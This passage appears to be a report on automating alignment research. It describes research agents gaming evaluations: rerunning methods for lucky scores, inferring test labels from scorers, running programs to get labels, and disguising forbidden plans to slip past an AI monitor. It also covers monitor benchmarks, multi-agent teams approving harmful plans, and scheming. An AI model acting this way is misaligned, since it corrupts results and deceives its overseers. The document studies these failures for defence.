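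To find out which approach works, researchers need difficult judgements with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that only specialists can answer, then testing whether an oversight method helps non-specialists answer them correctly. Research completed after a model's training data ends could also provide known answers. Bowkis and colleagues also propose planting errors in a large collection of papers and measuring which ones reviewers find with the help of agents. The *TASTE* benchmark by Baig and colleagues already measures one fuzzy judgement, the choice between research proposals, but its answers are the preferences of human researchers, so it can only show whether a model agrees with experts, who may be wrong.

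## Checking the work for cheating and error

Researchers need to know that a result is real before they ask what it shows about safety, because the agent may have cheated, made a mistake or had a lucky run. Agents have made results much easier to produce, but reading one carefully still takes a person about as long as before.

### Why checking can become the slowest stage

In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues got roughly 150 methods per alignment failure from five agents in up to 48 hours. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour to read a method's description, go through its code and look at the training logs. Reading all 150 would take almost 19 eight-hour days. The share that people can read is:

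*share read = reviewers × reports each reads per day ÷ reports written per day*

The agents write 75 reports a day, and one reviewer reads eight, or 11% of them. The laboratory would need more than nine reviewers to keep up, and twice as many if it doubled the number of agents. At $150 an hour, reading all 75 reports would cost $22,500, compared with $960 for the agents' model use.

Checking a single method is still easier than inventing it, and the difficulty comes from the number of methods to check. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them.

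Software companies already have this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. The company reached the target after ten months, and the number of code changes per reviewer also doubled. Automated reviews soon covered more changes than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so the lighter review did no visible harm. However, developers reverse a change only if somebody notices it is bad, and a false research result may not cause a noticeable failure.

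*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that the growing volume of code can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes a disagreement about how to respond. The company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code, while others want a person to remain accountable at every step.

A research laboratory can read only some of the methods its agents produce, because it doesn't need to use them all. Reading the top three methods in each of ten projects would take 30 hours instead of 1,500. These are also the methods most worth reading, since successful cheating moves a method up the leaderboard. But agents build on each other's findings, so a false result from a lower-ranked method can still mislead the whole team.

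### What research agents have done wrong

In the April study on weak-to-strong supervision, Wen and colleagues found four kinds of cheating, though they do not report how often each occurred:

- Using shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one. In the coding task, they worked out which AI model had written each program and which models' programs were usually right.
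- Picking lucky runs. Agents trained the same model many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training, and kept whichever did best on the test. In an extreme case, an agent used the luckiest model to train the next one and then repeated the process.
- Extracting answers from the scorer. Agents used the scores they received to infer the correct labels of some test questions.
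- Running the programs. The student model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, but agents tested the programs and used the results as labels.

Testing a program to find out whether it works is normally good engineering, but it was cheating here because the experiment was about supervising work that nobody can check directly. Researchers learn nothing about that difficulty from a method that avoids it. Agents could have used some of these shortcuts without intending to deceive, but the results would have been just as useless.

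None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

Chen and colleagues measured how often agents cheated in the August study. After each run, an AI monitor divided the full record of the agent's work, including its reasoning, into chunks and rated each from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a completed cheat). If any chunk was rated 4 or higher, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the whole record to confirm the suspected cheating. Of 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4%) involved cheating.

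In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark's format and tried to get it past the monitor, and in eight they disguised a forbidden plan when describing it. Some cases belong to more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became the reported winner.

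Running the same method several times and keeping only the best score can produce a surprisingly large gain. Suppose a method scores 40 on average, but individual results vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best of ten attempts will score about 43 on average. An agent would need three real improvements of one point each to achieve the same gain.

The 2.4% figure includes failed attempts, so successful cheating was rarer, but it leaves out any cheating that the monitor missed. If the monitor caught only half of the cases, the true rate of attempts was almost 5%. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents more intent on high scores might tamper with the scoring or select their results more cleverly. Even at 2.4% per method, a long search that covers 150 methods will contain three or four attempts on average.

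### How often agents take planted bait

Agents cheat much more when an easy shortcut is available and nobody checks their code. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents three kinds of data analysis task with a planted shortcut. In one kind, the training data and the public test shared sources, such as users, so an agent could look up a user's earlier values instead of learning to predict them. This raised the public score but did not help on a hidden test with new users.

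AI judges classified 57.1% of all runs as cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading because it recorded no experiments in many runs. For six of the seven agents, the records of most cheating runs showed that the agent had recognised the shortcut or questioned the method.

This rate is not comparable with the 2.4% in Anthropic's study. Prasad and colleagues planted the bait, used older models, and did not require a monitor to approve the code. They also counted whole runs, in which an agent could try many solutions, while Chen and colleagues counted individual methods.

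A warning against such shortcuts lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Most of this improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62% to 38%, while four models showed no significant change. Asking agents to assess the validity of every experiment as they recorded it made no difference. But Li and colleagues, who worked with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on other tasks, found that agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. The effect of a prohibition therefore seems to vary a lot between models and tasks. A prohibition is easy to include, but a laboratory shouldn't rely on it.

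### Finding one bad command among hundreds

If people can't read every record, they need AI monitors to show them where to look. Li and colleagues created HackBench to test such monitors. It contains 169 records of agents cheating on 13 machine learning tasks. The median record has more than a million characters, about as many as two novels, and 264 commands, only one of which is cheating.

Only 41 of the records contain cheating that the agents came up with themselves. Such cheating was rare and covered only a few types, so Li and colleagues made the other 128 records by having a model insert cheating commands into real ones and changing the later outputs to match. The inserted cheating includes inventing results, altering the grader and leaving out unfavourable runs.

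The monitor has to name the offending commands. *Precision* is the share of the commands it names that really are offences, and *recall* is the share of all offences that it names. Suppose an agent cheats in four commands. The monitor names five commands, and three of them are among the four. Its precision is 3/5, or 60%, and its recall is 3/4, or 75%. A monitor could achieve perfect recall by naming every command, or high precision by naming only the most obvious one, so researchers combine the two in the F1 score:

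*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

In this example, F1 is 67%. If either precision or recall is close to zero, so is F1.

The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an average F1 of 64.9 out of 100. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 61.5, and the other six models scored between 32 and 53. Claude Opus 5's average precision was 70% and its average recall was 73%. Those averages would give an F1 of 71, but its score is lower because Li and colleagues calculate F1 for each record before averaging. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the offences in the average record, almost as many as Claude Opus 5, but only 55% of the commands it named were offences.

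A monitor can score 65 without overlooking a third of all cheating. If a record contains one offence and the monitor names the right command and one innocent command, its F1 is 67%, though it missed nothing and a person could quickly see which of the two is the problem. But the scores may also be too favourable. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol screen the records for candidate natural cases, so HackBench probably lacks natural cheating that current models can't recognise.

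HackBench also doesn't test how often monitors flag honest agents, which matters when cheating is rare. Suppose 24 of 1,000 records contain cheating, and a monitor flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It will flag about 22 records with cheating and 49 without. People then have about 71 records to read instead of 1,000, but more than two thirds of those contain no cheating, and two or three records with cheating go unflagged.

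### What each check catches and misses

A laboratory can run cheap checks on every method and save the expensive ones for methods it wants to use.

A held-out test takes little computing time per method once somebody has built it, and it catches methods that depend on peculiarities of the data the agent worked with. In Prasad and colleagues' classification tasks, median accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the hidden test than on the public one in runs judged to have cheated, but only half a point lower in the others. The judges saw the hidden scores when they decided which runs had cheated, so this difference is not independent evidence that they were right.

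The agent must have no way to learn about the test questions. In the August study, the hidden data was stored under a separate user account, only the scoring program could read it, and agents received only summary scores. In the April study, agents could make unlimited submissions, which let them adapt their methods to the test and extract some of the answers.

A held-out test misses shortcuts that work on both the training data and the test data. Wen and colleagues tried to prevent this by testing on different or harder questions than those used in training, but in mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data still passed. The harder programming questions came from the same collection as the easier ones, so it is not surprising that some patterns carried over.

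Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets. This takes more work, because somebody has to find or build another set of questions with reliable answers. A new dataset can reveal that a method has narrow limits, but somebody still has to find out whether a shortcut is the cause. One of the two methods they transferred failed on code, for example, but not because of a shortcut. A new dataset will also miss a flaw it shares with the other datasets, such as a scoring program that favours long answers.

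Another check is to have the agent describe its method before it sees any results, much as medical researchers register a trial. The short papers in the August study were written this way. If an agent predicted an improvement on every benchmark but found it on only one, it could not pretend afterwards that this one had been its only target.

Such a description does not guard against lucky reruns, which made up two thirds of the cheating in that study, because rerunning an unchanged method doesn't make its description less accurate. An agent could also describe 20 methods and draw attention only to the one that worked. The laboratory therefore has to record every attempt.

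A description is useful only if it matches the code. In the August study, the monitor that compared the two also rejected a method if its description left out an important detail. The scoring program accepted only the exact version of the code that the monitor had approved. The monitor's check catches undeclared steps and forbidden data before the agent has used any training time.

*PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests how well agents can train language models, also uses an AI judge to look for forbidden steps. If the judge finds that an agent trained on test questions or substituted another model, the agent receives only the untrained model's score. Li and colleagues report that the benchmark's team still had to audit its leaderboard again after agents built training data around test questions and submitted models other than the ones they were assigned.

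Comparing code with its description can't reveal a mistake that both contain. It also works only if the monitor can recognize a misleading description, and in eight of Anthropic's cases the agents' descriptions were meant to mislead it. Because the check takes place before training, it can't show whether a result was due to luck.

Replication can expose a score that came from luck. In the lottery example, a method that scored 43 on its best attempt would average about 40 if someone else reran it several times with new random seeds. Four new runs would reduce the standard error to one point. In its July study of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR did more than 40 runs of every solution that was claimed to be an improvement, which exposed the two models whose gains were only noise.

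The computing time needed for replication depends on the experiment. Forty half-hour runs take 20 hours, while 40 runs of an experiment in which the failure takes three days to appear take 120 days, though many machines can share them. Laboratories should therefore replicate only the leading methods. They should also choose the seeds themselves. Replication will not expose a shortcut in the data or a bug in the code, because both produce the same false result every time. To find these problems, someone has to read the code or rewrite it independently.

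Human reading uses the scarcest time, but it can catch results that are reproducible and obey the rules as written, yet defeat their purpose. When METR showed the agents' speedrun changes to the contest's maintainer, the maintainer rejected two of them as too brittle. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 had trained past the end of the usual schedule and stopped as soon as the model hit the target. In the other, GPT-5.5 had frozen part of the model just before it reached the target. METR considers these changes a special case of reward hacking. The maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable but that the agents had fitted them too closely to this target.

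The maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Replication alone would therefore have overstated GPT-5.5's useful progress by a factor of about two.

Readers get tired, and some errors of judgement don't show up in the code or logs. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' methods, but they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that are hard to verify. They suggest also training agents to make their work understandable. For mathematical results, a proof-checking program can replace part of the reading.

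People should read some reports at random, as well as those on the leading methods and those a monitor flags, because random reading is the only way to estimate how much the monitor misses. If they read 60 randomly chosen reports and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that the cheating rate is below about 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, they would need to read about 300 and find none. This assumes that they would recognise any cheating in the reports.

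### When agents check each other

Having several agents work together may not make them safer, even though each can object to what the others do. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with 12 business tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. In ten tasks, a team of agents with different roles wrote a proposal for a consulting client, and in the other two, a team wrote software. In every task, the most profitable or popular solution conflicted with ethical guidelines.

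Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than a single agent on business goals but worse on ethics. One client, a bank, wanted to earn more from consumer loans. As Shen and colleagues describe in a shorter account, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances instead. The team proposed finding customers in poor areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

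An AI judge gave the ethics scores for the consulting tasks, but human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams found the same difference. They scored the teams' proposals 0.38 on average and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Single agents also refused more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap.

Shen and colleagues trace the problem to how the teams divided the work. An agent that only had to search the web or project revenue did not consider whether the whole plan was acceptable. When agents did raise concerns, the others ignored their emails and stopped writing to them. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one case, an agent building a news recommender devised a strategy that maximised misinformation. The agent that had to approve it had developed a more balanced approach, but approved the strategy without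 objecting.

The finding depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and in a software task about treating hospital patients, but it did not shrink in the news task. The GPT models showed no consistent gap. Team structure, such as whether there was a hierarchy, made little difference.

These were not research tasks, so the study doesn't show that teams of research agents cheat more than single agents. But research teams can fail in the same way if one agent prepares the data, another trains the model and a third reports the score, and none checks whether test data has leaked into the training data. In Anthropic's two alignment studies, each agent took its own method from idea to submission, so it could see the whole experiment. A laboratory that divides the work more finely should give every agent the complete rules and have somebody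 outside the team check the whole finished experiment. A review step inside the team may not be enough, since adding one did not close the gap in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

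## Theoretical and conceptual research

Some alignment research involves few experiments or none. Theorists try to work out what words such as "safe" or "deceptive" should mean for an AI system, and how a developer could prove that a system has such a property. Researchers often call this work serial because each idea builds on the last and may take years of thought. But in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, so it is less clear how much of the thinking has to take years.

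### Whether alignment researchers "stack"

Soares's toy model of serial time includes 25 years of theoretical work that nobody can speed up. He has also argued that alignment researchers do not "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a newcomer capable of leading research starts a new programme instead of speeding up an old one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early theorists, had programmes that did not help each other, and later arrivals also pursued separate programmes. Soares thinks assistants and other support could make one such leader about twice as fast.

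Soares argues that there are very many places to look for a solution, and that most people can't make progress without an intuition about where to look. Few people have one, and two people rarely have the same one. Soares tried several times to get leading researchers to pursue a single direction and failed, but regards working in separate directions as a normal way for a field to grow. If every research programme took exactly 30 years to succeed, starting more would not bring the solution any sooner.

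In practice, some programmes would probably succeed sooner than others, so starting more of them raises the chance of an early success. Suppose each takes at least five years, plus a further period that varies randomly and averages 25 years. If this period follows an exponential distribution, the expected wait for the first success among n independent programmes is:

*expected years = 5 + 25 ÷ n*

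One programme takes 30 years on average. With five programmes, the first success comes after ten years, and with 25 it comes after six, but no number of programmes can bring it below five. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the programmes vary in length and how short one can be. The formula assumes that every programme eventually succeeds, which is optimistic.

Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), doubted that safety research is less parallelizable than other AI research in the first place.

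Copies of one AI model presumably share intuitions, so a hundred of them could join the same research programme more easily than a hundred people could. But they would also tend to choose the same programme, much as Anthropic's agents converged on similar training methods. Adding agents to a programme may therefore help more than adding people, but agents may explore fewer directions, so a laboratory would still need people or different models to start new ones.

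### Research that experiments or proofs can check

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they use experiments or, in mathematics, formal methods. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people have to rely on thinking about the arguments. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

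Alignment research includes questions that no benchmark could settle. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer asks what the idea of an agent means and whether it is a good way to think about AI. Conitzer also asks whether researchers move too easily between theories of an abstract superintelligence and today's language models.

Carlsmith proposes to automate the research that experiments and formal methods can check, and then use that research to help automate conceptual research. AI agents would start by improving the methods people use to decide whether to trust an answer, without having to answer the philosophical questions yet.

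One such method is to study how a model's skills generalise. If people can judge physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. Success would be some evidence that a model trained on difficulties 1 and 2 will also do well on difficulty 3. Agents could run thousands of experiments like this in parallel and use the results to predict when a model's conceptual work is likely to be good.

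Another method is to examine how a model produced its answer. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because reputable professors wrote it and it went through review. Similarly, tools that reveal what a model is trying to do could justify some trust in an argument that people can't fully assess. Both methods can fail if the model is scheming, because it could behave well on everything people can check. Carlsmith therefore considers detecting and preventing scheming essential to the plan.

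The plan also needs somebody who can recognise good conceptual work. Carlsmith acknowledges that alignment researchers disagree about which existing research is good, so "as good as the top human experts" may mean different things to different people.

### Conceptual judgement in ordinary science

Critics object that the division makes ordinary science look easier to check than it is. One critic cites published neuroscience measurements of how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells), which were about one millisecond in one case and ten in another. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. According to the critic, one experiment had actually measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between the cells. To discover this, someone had to suspect that the researchers had misinterpreted the measurement.

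Carlsmith can accept this, because the division depends on how people evaluate a claim, not on the thinking needed to produce it. Once somebody suggests that the shorter time belongs to a different process, an experiment can test it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense because it made testable predictions.

The critic answers that people can check a suggestion only after someone has made it. A researcher can look into an omission that an agent points out, but has no similar way to confirm an agent's claim that nothing is missing. Training an agent on the errors it finds would reward it for finding some, but would not show how many it missed.

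This weakens Carlsmith's strategy but does not defeat it. Companies that want AI to do biology or develop better models face the same difficulty, so they have reason to work on it, and alignment researchers can use what those companies learn. But a hidden mistake in a safety argument may do more damage than one in a biology paper. Researchers could measure part of the problem by removing a known insight from old papers and testing how often agents supply the missing insight.

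### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics is a test of what happens when agents can have long, difficult reasoning reliably checked. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a function closely linked to the prime numbers equals zero. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove it that summer, but raised the share of zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

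Three months later, on November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof made with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The same month, OpenAI's systems settled two major problems in optimization. They also determined how many operations it takes, in a standard model of computation, to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Lean checked some of those proofs too.

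People contributed very different amounts to these results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports, citing *Quanta Magazine*, that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, while OpenAI obtained most of the results it released in October from a single prompt each. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

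The order in which these abilities arrived matters for Carlsmith's plan. Carlsmith worried that AI might learn to do science in general only once the systems were already dangerous. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that the order has been fortunate, because AI became superhuman at some research before it could act with broad autonomy in the world. Snider is responding to people who took the proof as a bad sign because they think models that can make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research. Both points can be true, in which case safety researchers have a powerful new tool but perhaps not much time to use it.

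### What a proof checker verifies

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a person or an agent writes definitions, a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step of the proof follows. If every step does, the statement is true of the objects as defined. The kernel can't check whether the definitions describe what people had in mind.

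The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a simple example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem could be written in Lean as a short statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as meaningful, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes a statement impossible to prove would soon come to light, but one that makes it too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose a theorem says that a model never causes a catastrophe, but "catastrophe" is mistakenly defined so that no event can count as one. The theorem then has a short, valid proof for every model, including the most dangerous ones.

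Buzzard recommends four checks on a proof in Lean. The statement in code has to mean the same as the one in ordinary language, the code has to compile, the theorem it proves has to be the one stated, and the proof must not depend on a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Riemann proof passed all four within a day:

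- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code.
- Two independent programs compared the theorem Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's statement, and found that they were the same.
- Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

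Most of this work ran on computers and in parallel. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 separate files, and one of the independent checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The extra checkers guard against an agent that exploits a flaw in Lean instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not yet seen an agent attempt this unprompted, but people had found several bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026.

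Checking a proof written for people takes much longer. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and Torres recounts that an expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

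Volunteers could check the Riemann proof so quickly partly because somebody had already written and vetted the statement. Other statements need much more preparation. Buzzard's post on Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, that takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. For a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, AI wrote about 5,600 lines of relevant definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

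Readers can also easily misunderstand what a formal proof covers. Roughly 290 OpenAI results came with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code did not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could have assumed it.

### Turning an alignment question into a theorem

For an alignment question, somebody has to write the statement from scratch. One such question, which ARC works on, is how often a model will do something catastrophic. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate that frequency from the model's weights, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The usual alternative is to run the model many times and count the failures, but this works badly for rare ones. If a model causes a catastrophe in one conversation in a million,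 a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding none. Researchers would need to test about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

To turn the question into mathematics, let C(y) be 1 if an output y is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Let D be the distribution of inputs that the model will receive, and let f be the model. Then:

*catastrophe rate = average of C(f(x)) over inputs x drawn from D*

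The researchers can now look for an estimator, a procedure that calculates this rate from the weights, and try to prove a limit ε on its error. The table shows how they could check each step.

| Step | What the researchers produce | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Define a catastrophe | The function C | Human judgement, with help from test cases |
| Describe the inputs | The distribution D | Data on past use, but not on future use |
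| State the theorem | For a given class of models, the estimator's average error is at most ε | Lean can check that the statement is well formed, but people must judge whether it is useful |
| Prove the theorem | A proof in Lean | Lean |
| Apply it to a real model | An estimated catastrophe rate | Experiments on failures common enough to count |

Lean can check only whether the proof is valid. An error in C or D would leave the proof valid but make the conclusion about safety wrong. Researchers at the AI Security Institute have a similar worry about shared assumptions.

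A theorem can also be correct and use good definitions but still be too weak. If it allows an error ε of one in a thousand, an estimate of zero does not rule out a catastrophe in one of every thousand conversations. A bound on the average error over many models can also hide a large error on one of them. Suppose an estimator is exactly right for 999 models out of 1,000 but gives a rate of zero for the last, whose true rate is 90%. Its average error is only 0.0009, so it meets the bound despite missing the dangerous model.

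Winer reports progress on a simpler version of the problem. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, from its weights. It takes less computation than running the network on random inputs to reach the same accuracy. The error limit is an average over networks with random weights, with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Neither condition holds for a trained model in use, so ARC hopes to track the structure that training adds to a model and use it to improve the estimate. ARC also still needs a way to describe real inputs and a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

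One of ARC's central concepts, "mechanistic" estimation, also has no clear definition yet. According to ARC's Matching Sampling Principle, every type of network has some mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as running the network on samples. Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivial, because sampling itself would count as the estimator. An agent told to prove that version could do so in a few lines of Lean without producing any insight. Winer explains that a mechanistic method never assumes that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This gives researchers an idea of what to look for, but a Lean proof would need a definition precise enough to decide every case.

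### AI and parallel work in alignment theory

Once theorists have a precise goal, many people or agents can work on it at once. Winer calls the search for estimators "extremely parallelizable", because one researcher can study transformers, the networks behind language models, while another studies an abstract model of computation or a system from physics. This supports Christiano's doubt about how serial safety research is, at least for this part of theory. But Winer also says that over about 15 months, progress on the technical problems clarified the larger picture, which led to more technical progress. Extra workers can speed up the technical part of that cycle, but someone has to understand the results before the next part can begin.

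Another group, the safety organisation Resolution, has already used agents on a large piece of theory. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the theory group Timaeus founded the organisation as Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). In October, its agents formalised the resolution of singularities, a theorem that lets mathematicians replace a shape that has sharp points or crossings with a smooth one. Resolution's researchers use the theorem in singular learning theory, which relates the geometry of a model's possible settings to how well the model handles new data.

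*Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that the work took about a week. A researcher and several agents first wrote a short plan for people to read and a 112-page plan of very small steps. A coordinating agent started other agents to work out the mathematics, write the Lean code and check that the project stayed on course. They produced about 600,000 lines at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution has since used this library to extend parts of the learning theory.

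The project shows that a small safety organisation can now do mathematical work that would have taken people far too long. It does not show that agents can invent a theory of alignment, because the theorem was decades old and the detailed plan closely followed published work. The expected safety benefit also depends on whether Resolution can use the theory to shape how models learn, as it hopes to.

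### Which theoretical work may still take years

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that not every deep theoretical problem needs years of human thought, but it doesn't directly test Soares's claim. In Soares's examples of slow work, such as Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, people found new concepts. The Riemann hypothesis was stated precisely from the beginning, but the question "will this AI remain safe when it is much more intelligent than we are?" has no precise statement.

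People's understanding has also lagged behind the proofs. Written versions of Alpöge's argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Agents can write explanations, but people then have to check them. In December, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) posted an anonymous proof of about 4.5 million lines in *Resolutions*, together with summaries by a language model. They warned that they could not guarantee that the summaries described the code correctly.

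A developer who has the right theorem about a model may be able to rely on it for a safety guarantee without understanding the proof. But while theorists are still looking for the right theorem, they need to know why a proof works, or why an attempt failed, so they can improve the definitions. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which is led by cryptographers, expects definitions and methods to develop together, as they did in cryptography. A new method may reveal the right concept, and a proof that something is impossible may force researchers to restate the problem.

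Fast proofs can considerably shorten the time it takes to develop a theory. Suppose a theory needs ten rounds of revision, and in each round theorists spend a year working out what their definitions imply and three months deciding how to change them. That takes twelve and a half years. If AI agents reduce the year to a week, it takes about two years and eight months, almost all of it spent deciding what to change. Making the proofs instant would save only about two more months.

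Agents could also reduce the number of rounds by testing several definitions at once. An agent might prove that some obviously dangerous model satisfies a proposed definition of "safe", though no proof can show that a definition captures what people want. Theorists could then discard the failed definition within days instead of building on it for a year. This is a practical form of Carlsmith's strategy of using research that people can check to help with research that they can't. People would still have to agree that the model in the counterexample is dangerous, and somebody would have to propose a better definition. The mathematical results of 2026 give little evidence about how well AI can propose definitions, because in the most famous cases people had written down the question long before.

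## Whether automation helps safety research more than capabilities research

Research agents that speed up safety research can speed up capabilities research too. Whether this makes AI safer depends on differential progress, which is progress in safety relative to progress in capabilities. To find out how automation affects it, researchers would have to compare two rates:

*relative speed-up = speed-up of safety research ÷ speed-up of capabilities research*

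Automation favours safety if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research, but that may not be enough. Suppose that, at the old pace, capabilities researchers would need four years to build a certain kind of system, and safety researchers would need six years to learn how to control it. The safety work is finished first only if its speed-up is more than 1.5 times (6 ÷ 4) that of capabilities research. If capabilities research goes twice as fast, safety research has to go more than three times as fast. If both go twice as fast, the safety work is finished one year after the system is built instead of two, but capabilities research gets as far in that year as it used to get in two. Legislators and others whose work hasn't sped up also have half as long to prepare.

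Researchers would need to measure the rate of progress in safety and in capabilities before and after automation, using the same measure both times, and estimate how much of each change came from AI instead of hiring or computing power. For capabilities, the measure can be a collection of benchmarks. For safety, it might be the time a team needs to find and fix a new failure of a given difficulty, or the number of errors that outsiders find in a safety assessment. Counting papers or experiments wouldn't work, because agents can produce more of both without solving any problem sooner.

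### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about capabilities research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Brinsa points out that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

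Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, and readers can't check how METR weighed it.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR analysed in several ways.

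| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up of capabilities progress |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 better reflects how uncertain an estimate based on the index alone is. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

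METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

### What a doubling implies, and the replies

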